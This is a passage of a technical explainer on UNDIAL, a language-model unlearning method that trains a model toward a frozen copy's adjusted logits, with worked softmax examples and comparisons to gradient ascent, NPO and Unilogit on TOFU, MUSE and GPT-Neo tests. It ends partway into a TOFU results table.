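# UNDIAL: unlearning in language models by self-distillation with adjusted logits

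## Why unlearning by gradient ascent breaks a language model

UNDIAL trains a language model to stop reproducing chosen parts of its training text. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, take a frozen copy of the model's own predictions, lower the score of each token to be forgotten, and train the model to match the result. In their tests, this training remained stable, while earlier methods ruined the model. The model probably still retains the text, though. When Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, retrained unlearned models on only twenty of the forgotten examples, the models recovered much of the rest. This happened with all fourteen methods they tried, including UNDIAL.

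Dong and colleagues call the method "robust" in the version published in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They mean that training stays stable when the amount of text grows, the settings change or deletion requests arrive one after another. The word does not cover resistance to attempts to recover the deleted text.

UNDIAL was designed to avoid the problems of two older methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which were the usual baselines in 2023 and 2024. Many other methods have appeared since. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods and ranked SimNPO, a later variant of NPO, first. But understanding UNDIAL's design requires knowing what goes wrong with the two older methods.

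### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the training data contained the sentence "Anna Berg lives in Oslo", and only three tokens could fill the last place. The model gives "Oslo" a logit of 4.5, "Bergen" 2 and "Paris" 1. The exponentials are 90.0, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 100.1, so the probabilities are about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Adding ten to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

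Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true token; here it is about 0.11. Gradient descent then changes the model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the true token and 0 elsewhere. So a step pushes the logit of "Oslo" up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, or 0.1, and pushes each rival's logit down in proportion to that rival's probability. These pushes shrink toward zero as p approaches 1, which is why ordinary training settles.

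### Memorized text, and the model that never saw it

After enough of these pushes on the same passage, the model memorizes it and, given the beginning, continues it word for word. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used passages already known to be easy to extract from GPT-Neo, a family of open models. The 2.7-billion-parameter version correctly predicted 93% of the tokens in such passages, compared with 34% in similar text outside its training data. Given the first 100 tokens of a page of publishers' addresses, a smaller version reproduced the rest.

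Publishers' addresses are harmless, but the same thing happens with private ones. Jang and colleagues cite Iruda, a Korean chatbot that faced a privacy lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Dong and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask for their personal data to be removed. Copyright holders also have reasons to want their work removed.

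The clean solution is to delete the passage from the training data and retrain from scratch. Jang and colleagues estimate that, for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 3.5 million times as much computation as their unlearning method, and every new deletion request would require retraining again. Researchers are therefore interested in unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of the chosen data.

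The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is data whose knowledge the model should keep. The retain-only model is a reference model trained without the forget set. It is the standard for success because a perfectly unlearned model would behave just like it. In practice nobody has a retain-only version of a large model, so researchers build benchmarks where one is easy to train. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, uses question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The model learned about them only in a short round of extra training, so researchers can easily repeat that round with some of these people left out.

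The retain-only model still gives forgotten text a nonzero probability. It never saw the sentence about Anna Berg, but it might give "Oslo" a probability of 0.1 because Berg is a common name in Norway and Oslo is its largest city. Unlearning should stop when the probability of "Oslo" falls to about that level.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent (GA), about the simplest unlearning method, raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, Jang and colleagues maximize the sum of −log p(x_t | x_<t), where x_<t is all the tokens before x_t, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of log p. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the rationale in *Negative Preference Optimization*, raising the loss on the forget set should roughly undo the training that lowered it.

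Gradient ascent minimizes the logarithm of p, the probability the model assigns to the target token. This logarithm falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the objective has no minimum and some further change can always improve it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that such a change can come from lowering the target token's logit or raising the logits of the other tokens.

The gradient makes matters worse. Ascent uses the same derivative as descent with the opposite sign, so the downward push on the target logit also has size 1 − p. As the target token's probability p falls toward 0, this push grows toward 1.

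| Probability of "Oslo" | Loss, −log p | Downward push on its logit, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

When the token's probability has fallen to 0.1, unlearning is complete if the guess about the retain-only model is right, but the push on the logits is nine times as strong as at the start. At 0.001, the push is almost at its maximum. Cutting the probability by another factor of a thousand would change nothing a user could notice, but each step would still push on the logits about as hard.

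In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute the same fault to the factor 1/p in the gradient, which they write as 1/p times the gradient of p. This factor becomes very large for tokens the model has already forgotten. The two accounts agree, because the derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), and multiplying this by 1/p leaves 1 − p. The push on the logit therefore stays bounded, but it does not fade as the model forgets the token.

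These updates affect more than the target sentence because all sentences share the same weights. In the last layer of a typical language model, the logit of "Oslo" is the product of a weight vector for "Oslo" and a vector h that encodes the text so far. A GA step on the sentence about Anna Berg subtracts a multiple of (1 − p)h from that weight vector. This also changes the logit of "Oslo" after an unrelated text such as "The capital of Norway is", which has its own vector h′. The change is proportional to (1 − p) times the inner product of h and h′. The logit falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative, and in both cases the model loses some of its knowledge of Norway. One such step is harmless, but hundreds of steps at nearly full strength are not, and they also change the lower layers, which all texts share too.

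*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) derives this spillover exactly for linear regression. Its "retain cross-leverage" measures how strongly a change aimed at a forget example affects the output on a retain example. It corresponds to the inner product above, with a correction for the directions that the retain data already determine. For neural networks the result holds only as a local approximation, in which the damage depends on how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's internal geometry, as well as on how long one trains.

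Wang and colleagues measured the overlap in a real model, Llama-2-7B, while GA removed 5% of the TOFU data over about 60 steps. At each step they took the inner product of the gradients of the unlearning objective and of the loss on a given set of data. A negative value means that the step worsens the model's performance on that data. The values for retained data turned strongly negative and were similar in size and timing to those for the forget set, so the harm was about as large as the intended effect. The harm was greatest in the first third of the layers, which they take to hold general knowledge.

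In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) also prove that if the loss of a plain feedforward network goes to infinity under gradient ascent, the logits must as well. Then either the weights of the last layer grow without bound or, where nothing limits the signals entering that layer, its gradients keep growing. In their account, one rival token ends up with nearly all the probability because ascent raises each rival in proportion to the probability it already has. That fits the repeated words that collapsed models produce, though a proof about logits can't establish that it is the cause.

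Jang and colleagues reported that GA did little or no damage to their larger models. The main reason is that they stopped training once the model predicted the target passages no better than text it had never seen. This stopping rule is not part of the objective, which would have kept falling with further training. Unlearning small amounts of text at a time also helped. The larger models held up well on standard benchmarks after forgetting 32 passages at once, but forgetting 128 at once did substantial harm at every model size. Forgetting the same 128 in four batches of 32 did almost no harm.

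### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues named the failure "catastrophic collapse" and put it down to the speed at which GA moves away from the original model. Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, slows it down. They started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half. The loss for a text is

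(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β),

where p is the probability of the whole text under the current model, p_ref its probability under the original one, and β a positive constant chosen in advance. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β).

At the start, p equals p_ref and the factor is 1, so NPO begins as plain GA. As the text becomes less likely, the factor shrinks toward zero. If β goes to zero, the factor stays at 1 and NPO reduces to GA.

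The push fades much faster when β is larger. If β = 0.1 and a text has become e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely, the ratio raised to the power β is e⁻¹, or 0.37. The factor is then 0.54, so more than half the push is left. With β = 0.5, the value Wang and colleagues used for NPO in their comparison of methods on TOFU, the factor for the same text would be only 0.013.

The factor also depends on the text's length, because the ratio covers the whole text. In an answer of 100 tokens, a drop of e¹⁰ means that each token has kept 90% of its probability on average, so the model has forgotten very little and a strong push is appropriate. If each token falls to 61% of its original probability, the text becomes e⁵⁰ times less likely and the factor falls to 0.013, even at β = 0.1. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues saw the average factor drop quickly from 1 toward 0 in their runs, although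 the e¹⁰ example alone would suggest a slow decline. All tokens also share a single factor, so one deeply suppressed token can switch off the push on the entire text, including tokens the model still predicts with confidence, as Yin and colleagues point out.

So NPO diverges from the starting model more slowly than GA, sometimes much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting, a two-class logistic regression whose forget examples barely overlap. There, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with its logarithm under NPO. The distance under NPO still grows without limit. The NPO loss has a lower bound of zero, but it approaches that bound only as the probability of the forget text goes to zero, well below what the retain-only model would assign. Zhang and colleagues accept this, calling some divergence "necessary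 and perhaps unavoidable" in a procedure meant to reverse training. Dong and colleagues disagree, and report that NPO eventually collapses too, though later than GA.

### Adding a loss on the retain set

The usual remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. Each step of gradient difference raises the loss on forget examples and lowers the ordinary loss on retain examples. *TOFU* draws one random retain example for every forget example to limit computation. Another variant penalizes the difference between the current and original models' predictions on retain data, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wang and colleagues found that this penalty protected retained knowledge more strongly. They also found that every unlearning objective they examined, including NPO, somewhat harmed performance on other data when used alone, so they still consider a retain-data term necessary.

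Adding a retain loss helps. When Zhang and colleagues used NPO to remove 10% of the TOFU data, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 preserved more of the model's general ability and also brought it closer to the retain-only model on the forget set. They guess that the retain loss preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the facts. At a weight of 5, the forgetting got worse again. The right weight also depends on the task. They used 5 to forget half of the data and 12 to forget 90%.

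Adding a retain loss does not make the retain-only model the end point. Zhao and colleagues write the combined objective as the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. At ρ = 0 this is retraining on the retain set, and any positive ρ moves the optimum away from the retain-only model unless that model already predicts the forget set perfectly. They show that in linear regression an optimum exists only if ρ is not too large for how distinctive the forget examples are. Otherwise the ascent term outweighs the retain loss and the objective again falls without limit. In language models, Garg and colleagues still saw weights grow excessively under gradient difference.

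The retain set also has a practical limit, because it is a sample that has to represent everything else the model knows. Where it covers that knowledge poorly, little counteracts the updates from the forget set. Neither term of the objective sets a target probability for "Oslo".

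## How UNDIAL works and why its training settles

UNDIAL trains one copy of the model, the student, on targets from a frozen copy, the teacher. Researchers call this self-distillation because the student learns from an earlier version of itself.

### The algorithm

Dong and colleagues print the loss function in their appendix, as about thirty lines of Python. For each batch of forget text, the code goes through these steps:

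1. It runs the student on the text, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. It runs the teacher on the same text with gradient tracking switched off, so training can't alter the teacher.
3. It shifts the text by one place, so that each set of logits lines up with the token that actually came next.
4. It subtracts γ, the unlearning strength, from the teacher's logit for that token and leaves all other logits alone. The printed code fixes γ at 10.
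5. It applies softmax to the adjusted logits, which gives the target distribution p_adj.
6. It computes the cross-entropy between p_adj and the student's probabilities p_θ, which is −Σ p_adj(v) · log p_θ(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

The optimizer then lowers this loss by ordinary gradient descent. The loss uses no retain set. UNDIAL needs one more copy of the model in memory and one more forward pass per batch than normal training.

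The method first appeared under another name in February 2024, in *Unmemorization in Large Language Models via Self-Distillation and Deliberate Imagination* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024). That preprint called γ the "imagination strength" and described the method as raising every logit except that of the memorized token. This gives the same probabilities as lowering the one logit, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. Dong and colleagues posted the revised version in October 2024. The preprint lowered whichever token the teacher ranked first, assuming it was the memorized one, while UNDIAL lowers the token that appears in the text, so the two rules differ wherever the teacher's first choice is wrong.

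### What subtracting γ does

Let p be the teacher's probability for the actual next token x, and let Z be the sum of the exponentials of all its logits. The exponential for x is then pZ, and those of all the other tokens add up to (1 − p)Z. Subtracting γ from the logit of x multiplies its exponential by e^(−γ) and changes nothing else. Z cancels, which leaves

p_adj(x) = p·e^(−γ) / (1 − p + p·e^(−γ)).

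The probability of every other token v goes from p(v) to p(v) / (1 − p + p·e^(−γ)). The divisor is the same for all of them, so a token that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. The odds of x, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by e^(−γ), which is about 1/20 for γ = 3 and 1/22,000 for γ = 10.

Suppose the forget set also contains "Anna Berg works as a dentist", and the teacher gives "dentist" a probability of 0.90, "doctor" 0.06 and "nurse" 0.04. With γ = 3, the targets are about 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28. "Doctor" is now the most likely word, and still one and a half times as likely as "nurse".

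The same γ lowers a token's probability much less when the model has memorized the token more firmly. If "dentist" starts at a probability of 0.999, γ = 3 lowers it only to about 0.98, and a student that matched this target perfectly would still reveal Anna Berg's profession nearly every time. With γ = 10, the target falls to about 0.04.

Dong and colleagues write that subtracting γ encourages the model to produce its second choice instead, which is true only if γ exceeds the token's logit lead over that second choice. This lead equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first example it is ln(0.90/0.06), or 2.7, so γ = 3 is just enough. A larger γ can still fail if the rest of the probability is spread thinly. When "dentist" starts at 0.999 and no other token has more than 0.00004, γ = 10 lowers its target probability to about 0.04 but leaves it narrowly in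 first place.

### Why training settles

Dong and colleagues argue that UNDIAL is stable because its target distribution is well defined, whereas gradient ascent and NPO have no end point. Most of this argument follows from the loss.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logits is p_θ − p_adj. In the first example, the student starts identical to the teacher, so the first step pushes "dentist" down with a strength of 0.90 − 0.31 = 0.59 and pushes "doctor" and "nurse" up with strengths of 0.35 and 0.24. These pushes fade to zero as the student approaches the target. If the student overshoots and "dentist" drops to 0.10, the derivative becomes −0.21 and the next step pushes the word back up, whereas gradient ascent and NPO never reverse their push.

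The loss also can't fall below the entropy of p_adj, which is about 1.08 in the example. It equals this entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_adj to p_θ, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) likewise credits a well-defined target distribution with stabilizing a different method, which flattens the model's predictions on forget text toward a uniform distribution.

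Because the teacher never changes, the floor and the target stay fixed during training. This doesn't prove that training converges. The loss is convex in the logits, so any minimum is a global one, but the optimizer adjusts the weights, and the logits depend on the weights in a complicated way. Steps that are too large can harm the student before it gets near its target. In the preprint, Dong and colleagues found that too high a learning rate steadily lowered the quality of the generated text at γ = 10, and they recommended a smaller one.

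### What the fixed target leaves open

The target constrains the student's predictions only on the forget text. Many settings of the weights produce the same predictions there, and the loss is the same whether a setting preserves or damages the rest of the model. As with gradient ascent, the updates also affect other texts because the weights are shared. This side effect should stop growing once training settles, since the updates shrink, but no term in the loss repairs it.

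Results on MUSE-News, a benchmark made from BBC News articles, show this side effect. Dong and colleagues trained with γ at 2, 4 and 8, and training settled in each case. All three runs ended up about equally far from the benchmark's reference model on the forget articles, but a larger γ left the model farther from its reference on the retain articles.

UNDIAL can severely damage knowledge the model is meant to retain. In *Unilogit*, Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025) ran UNDIAL on the same benchmark with γ = 4 and an added loss term to protect that knowledge. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model's score on questions about the retain articles fell from 55.0 before unlearning to 53.0. At 0.0001, it fell to 26.5. Dong and colleagues had reported stable training at the higher rate, but they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. This limits how the model can change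 and may explain part of the difference.

Another gap in the argument is that the target comes from the model that memorized the data. In "Anna Berg lives in Oslo", a γ of 4.4 would lower the probability of "Oslo" from 0.9 to the 0.1 assumed for the retain-only model. But both models might give "in" a probability of 0.95 after "Anna Berg lives", because English grammar makes it likely there. The right γ for that token is zero, and a γ of 4.4 would cut its target to 0.19. A single γ for every token therefore can't reproduce the retain-only model, however well it is chosen.

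The relative probabilities of the other tokens also come from the original model. If "Bergen" is the runner-up only because another sentence to be forgotten mentions that Anna Berg grew up there, lowering "Oslo" raises the probability of a second fact the model is meant to forget. Training on that other sentence lowers "Bergen" in that sentence's context, but not necessarily in this one.

Vasilev and colleagues measured how far UNDIAL's targets were from the retain-only model's predictions on 100 forget samples from MUSE-News. As they reduced γ, the distance shrank toward that of the original model, whose predictions are the targets at γ = 0. So at the strengths they tried, the targets were on average farther from the retain-only model than the original model's predictions were. They conclude that targets built only from the original model cannot get closer to the retain-only model, though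 they allow that a carefully tuned γ might do better. The "Oslo" example shows that this conclusion goes too far, but their measurement is what one would expect if most tokens in a news article are like "in" and few are like "Oslo".

### FUNDIAL: training only on nouns or names

Function words carry little of the information one wants to remove, so Dong and colleagues developed a variant called Focused UNDIAL, or FUNDIAL, which counts the loss only at positions where the next token belongs to a chosen class. They used spaCy, a standard language-processing tool, to pick out either nouns or named entities.

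Dong and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters. They measured extraction likelihood, which is based on how many three-token sequences in the model's continuations match the memorized text, and MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles human writing. FUNDIAL gave a better trade-off between the two measures than training on all tokens, and training stayed stable at γ = 30.

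The UNDIAL paper cautions that nouns and entities are a very simple stand-in for sensitive information. For example, the most damaging word in "Anna Berg was convicted in 2019" is the verb "convicted". The paper suggests that an automatic detector of private data could replace these fixed word classes.

It isn't entirely clear which variant produced the main GPT-Neo scores. In the preprint, Dong and colleagues sometimes used "deliberate imagination" for the whole method and sometimes only for the version restricted to selected tokens. They listed scores there under that name, and the same scores appear in the 2025 paper as those of plain UNDIAL. After training with γ = 10, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still ranked 78% of the memorized tokens first. That is easier to explain if training skipped the function words, although it could also mean training stopped well short of the target.

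Later work supports selecting which tokens to unlearn. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) rank the tokens of each forget text by the probability the original model gives them. They assume that the least predictable tokens, such as names and dates, carry the specific information. Their training target gives these tokens zero probability and keeps the original model's prediction at every other position. FUNDIAL, by contrast, applies no loss at the positions it skips, so it does nothing to preserve the model's predictions there.

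On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, Hu and colleagues varied the share of tokens they suppressed from 10% to 100%. Shares of 50% to 75% gave the best trade-off between forgetting and general ability. Suppressing all of the tokens, which they describe as "essentially" UNDIAL, was strictly worse than suppressing a smaller share. This match is approximate because removing a token entirely amounts to an infinite γ, and UNDIAL with a moderate γ might do better. When they suppressed only some of the tokens, general ability stayed within 0.02 of a constant level for tens of thousands of steps after convergence. It drifted more when they suppressed every token, which suggests that much of the protection for the model comes from the unmodified positions.

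### Unilogit: a target without γ

Vasilev and colleagues object that a fixed γ needs tuning, along with the learning rate, and doesn't adjust to the individual token. Their method, Unilogit, gives the token to be forgotten a target probability of 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 0.00003.

The required logit follows from the softmax formula. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, the new logit z must satisfy e^z / (e^z + S) = 1/|V|, so e^z = S / (|V| − 1), the average of the other exponentials. In UNDIAL's terms, each token gets its own γ, equal to ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(|V| − 1), where p is the token's original probability. With Llama 2's vocabulary, γ is 12.6 for a token with probability 0.90 and 17.3 for one with probability 0.999.

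Vasilev and colleagues justify the uniform value as representing complete uncertainty, since they have no information about what the retain-only model would predict. But the context often gives some hint, as the surname Berg does. Unilogit's target for "Oslo" is thousands of times lower than the retain-only model's 0.1, and it sets the same target for the word "in". The method solves the problem with firmly memorized tokens but not the one with ordinary tokens.

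Unilogit differs from UNDIAL in two other ways. It reverses the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes any token to which the student still assigns high probability and the target assigns almost none. It also computes the targets from the current student instead of the frozen teacher. The reasoning is that if unlearning brings the student closer to the retain-only model, its predictions become a better basis for the next target. In the Unilogit paper's measurements on MUSE-News, the targets moved closer to the retain-only model during training and ended up nearer to it than UNDIAL's targets or the original model.

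Computing the targets from the model being trained makes training less stable than in UNDIAL. The push on the forgotten token still vanishes once its probability reaches 1/|V|, but the odds among the other tokens no longer have a fixed reference. If they drift during training, the next target includes the drift. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept the original model as the reference for a related method that handles programming code, where small disruptions easily break the syntax.

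Vasilev and colleagues compared the two methods on MUSE-News, on RWKU (a benchmark about famous people that provides no retain data) and on product listings from an e-commerce site. The scores below measure how much of the correct text or answer the model produces. For material the model should forget, lower scores are better until they reach the retain-only model's score, where such a model exists.

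| Test | Model | Forgotten material | Retained or related material |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News | Original | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| | Retain-only | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| | UNDIAL, γ = 4 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| | Unilogit, low learning rate | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| | UNDIAL, γ = 8 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| | Unilogit, higher learning rate | 52.4 | 50.9 |
| RWKU | Original | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| | UNDIAL | 57.2 | 65.5 |
| | Unilogit | 20.4 | 65.7 |
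| Listings of a mid-sized seller | Original | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| | UNDIAL | 15.1 | 75.9 |
| | Unilogit | 0.2 | 78.2 |

On MUSE-News, Unilogit's advantage is small. When the two methods score nearly the same on retained material, Unilogit forgets 1.5 points more, and both remain far from the retain-only model. With stronger unlearning, the gap in forgetting grows to about 3.5 points, and Unilogit also retains more.

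The gap on RWKU is much larger, and the choice of γ may explain much of it. Vasilev and colleagues mention γ = 5 for one of their better UNDIAL runs. At that setting, a token with probability 0.999 would have a target of 0.87, so even a student that reached its target would keep giving the answers it knows best. Raising the learning rate fifty-fold, from 0.0000002 to 0.00001, lowered UNDIAL's score on forgotten material only from 60.6 to 57.2. Even plain gradient ascent did better, scoring 39.3 on forgotten material and 74.0 on related material. A larger γ might have narrowed the gap, but Vasilev and colleagues object to having to find the right value.

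A version of Unilogit with targets from the original model did worse than the standard version but still beat UNDIAL, so the moving target explains only part of the improvement.

Unilogit can also badly damage a model. In another run on the mid-sized seller's listings, the score on related listings fell from 80.8 to 25.8, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 60.8% to 54.4%.

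## What tests of the unlearned models' outputs show

### Memorized passages in GPT-Neo

Dong and colleagues first tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo with 200-token passages from the same collection of easily extracted text that Jang and colleagues had used. They also used two of that study's measures. Memorization accuracy (MA) is the share of positions where the model, given the true text up to that point, ranks the correct next token first. For extraction likelihood (EL), the model is given a prefix and continues the text. ELₙ is the share of n-token sequences in its continuation that also occur in the true remainder, averaged over prefixes of different lengths. To save computation, Dong and colleagues took a prefix only every 40 tokens, so each passage contributes about four measurements.

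A model can bring both scores to zero by writing nonsense, so Dong and colleagues also had the unlearned models continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages and scored the results with MAUVE, perplexity and a repetition score. MAUVE turns the generated and human texts into vectors, groups the vectors into clusters and compares how the two sets of texts are distributed across the clusters. A MAUVE score near 1 means the two sets are hard to tell apart. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the generated text is, and the repetition score measures how often it repeats three-token sequences.

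These results are for the 125-million-parameter model. For gradient ascent (GA) and NPO, unlearning strength is the number of epochs, or passes through the forget set.

| Model | EL₃ | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-Neo | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 0.035 |
| GA, 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10.5 | 0.163 |
| GA, 5 epochs | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.990 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 0.077 |
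| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 0.010 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 0.005 |

At mild strength, NPO does as well as UNDIAL. Both cut EL almost in half, and NPO's MAUVE is slightly higher. But one more epoch of NPO ruins the model's writing, while UNDIAL at γ = 10 reaches a lower EL and keeps a MAUVE of 0.450. Stopping NPO partway through its second epoch might have given a usable model, but someone would have to find that stopping point. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that NPO can do comparably well with careful tuning. UNDIAL is much less sensitive to its setting. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changed EL only to 0.013 and MAUVE to 0.437, because at γ = 10 the target for a token that started at a probability of 0.9 is already about 0.0004, and a larger γ can lower it very little further.

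UNDIAL still damaged the model's output. At γ = 10, MAUVE fell by more than a third and perplexity nearly quadrupled. Perplexity is hard to interpret on its own, because the GA model that had collapsed into writing "the the the" has the lowest value in the table. UNDIAL's text was less repetitive than the original model's, so its high perplexity probably reflects odd word choices. In one published sample at γ = 10, the model writes mostly grammatical but rambling sentences about a video game.

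Average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.503 to 0.499 under UNDIAL. This is weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge, because it scored close to chance on some of these benchmarks before unlearning. It started at 28% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and at 52% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%.

Larger models kept more of their writing quality. With γ = 10 and training of all weights, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's EL₃ fell from 0.344 to 0.070, while its MAUVE fell only from 0.781 to 0.736. The 2.7-billion-parameter model, trained with LoRA, fell from 0.389 to 0.089 on EL₃ and from 0.800 to 0.774 on MAUVE. Dong and colleagues give no GA or NPO results at these sizes, so it isn't clear how much of this is due to UNDIAL and how much to model size.

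MA remained high, falling only from 0.953 to 0.777 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 0.966 to 0.768 in the larger one. Jang and colleagues' stopping rule requires both EL and MA to drop to the level of unseen text, which for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is 0.057 for EL₁₀ and 0.333 for MA. UNDIAL meets the EL condition with an EL₁₀ of 0.016 but fails the MA condition, because MA is still more than twice the level of unseen text.

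EL can fall this far while MA stays high because EL is measured on the model's own continuation, which one wrong token leads away from the text. For MA, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even after a mistake. If errors were independent, a model with an MA of 0.953 would follow the passage for about 20 tokens before its first mistake, and one with an MA of 0.777 for about 3.5. So UNDIAL largely stopped long verbatim copying, but anyone who already has part of the passage can still often get the next token from the model.

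A model that had reached UNDIAL's target should have a much lower MA, though this is an inference from the formula that Dong and colleagues don't test. At γ = 10, a token keeps first place in the target only if the original model gave it over 22,000 times the probability of the runner-up. For the MA of 0.777 to match the target, more than four fifths of the tokens the original model ranked first would need a lead that large. At γ = 3, a lead of 20 to 1 is enough, yet MA was hardly higher, at 0.795. If training had covered the tokens with leads between 20 to 1 and 22,000 to 1 and reached its target, raising γ from 3 to 10 should have moved all of them out of first place.

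### News articles and Llama 2

The second study used Llama-2-7B and MUSE-News, where the forget set contains about 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets six criteria for unlearning. The model should not reproduce the text verbatim, answer questions about it or reveal that the text was in its training data (privacy leakage). It should also remain useful, and stay so when the forget set is large and when several unlearning requests arrive in a row. Dong and colleagues report on all of these except verbatim reproduction and privacy leakage.

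Dong and colleagues took the baseline scores from the MUSE paper. The original model scored 63.9 on questions about the forget articles and 55.2 on questions about the retain articles. GA and NPO without retain data scored zero on both. NPO with a penalty for changing predictions on retain data scored 49.0 and 45.4. Dong and colleagues varied γ and found settings of UNDIAL with a better trade-off than any baseline, without using retain data.

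The comparison is less direct than it looks because UNDIAL used LoRA and the baseline results came from another group's runs. In those runs, Lee and colleagues checked each model after every epoch and stopped once its retain score fell below 55.0, the score of the retain-only model. GA and NPO had already lost everything by the first check that found them below this score. This shows how abruptly they collapse, but not how much checking more often might have preserved.

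For their training curves, Dong and colleagues ran GA and NPO themselves, at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00003. They tracked how far each model's predictions were from those of MUSE's reference models. GA moved away quickly, while NPO hardly moved at first, then briefly began to unlearn before collapsing. UNDIAL approached the reference and leveled off. It also leveled off at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001 with γ from 2 to 16. This is good evidence that UNDIAL trains stably, but weaker evidence of how the methods compare at their best, because both learning rates in the comparison with GA and NPO are higher than MUSE's 0.00001, and a higher rate causes collapse sooner.

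Dong and colleagues then enlarged the forget set in steps to 3.3 million tokens and, in a separate test, made four unlearning requests one after another. UNDIAL's score on the retain articles held up reasonably well as the forget set grew. In the sequential test, it stayed above 0.4 through all four requests, compared with about 0.55 for the original model. The scores for every version of GA and NPO fell close to zero by the last request, even for those that used retain data.

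These two tests measured only retained knowledge, so a method that did nothing would have scored highest. In MUSE, for example, a method called task vectors, which subtracts a weight change learned from the forget set, kept a retain score of 55.8 but scored 66.2 on the forget articles, no lower than before unlearning. UNDIAL did make the model forget something in the basic test, but Dong and colleagues don't show how much the model forgot from the larger sets, or whether articles from the first request stayed forgotten after the fourth.

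A later comparison covers privacy leakage, one of the missing criteria. MUSE measures it with a membership inference attack, which uses the model's probabilities to tell forget articles from similar articles the model never saw. A score of 0 means the attack does as well as it would against the retain-only model, and a score near −100 means it still identifies the forget articles almost perfectly. The original model scores −99.8, and UNDIAL scores −99.5 in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026).

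UNDIAL's targets may be part of the reason. With γ = 3, the probability of "Oslo" in the sentence about Anna Berg falls from 0.9 to 0.31. That may be low enough for the model to name another city, but it is still about three times the 0.1 assumed for the retain-only model. A text made of such tokens would be hard to extract but still easy to recognize as training data. Training that stops short of the target would have the same effect.

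### Tuned comparisons on TOFU

Dorna and colleagues tested eight methods for removing 10% of the TOFU data, or 400 question-and-answer pairs, from a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. They gave each method 27 trials to find good settings. For UNDIAL, the trials covered three learning rates, strengths of 3, 10 and 30, and three weights for a loss on retain data, which they added to the method.

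They scored each method on three things:

- **Memorization** combines four measures of how well the model still knows the answers, inverted so that a higher score means more forgetting. One is the share of answer tokens the model ranks first, which is essentially MA.
- **Privacy** is how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those for the retain-only model.
- **Utility** combines knowledge of other authors and of the world with the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors, relative to the model before unlearning.

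The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which stays low if any one of them is low.

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
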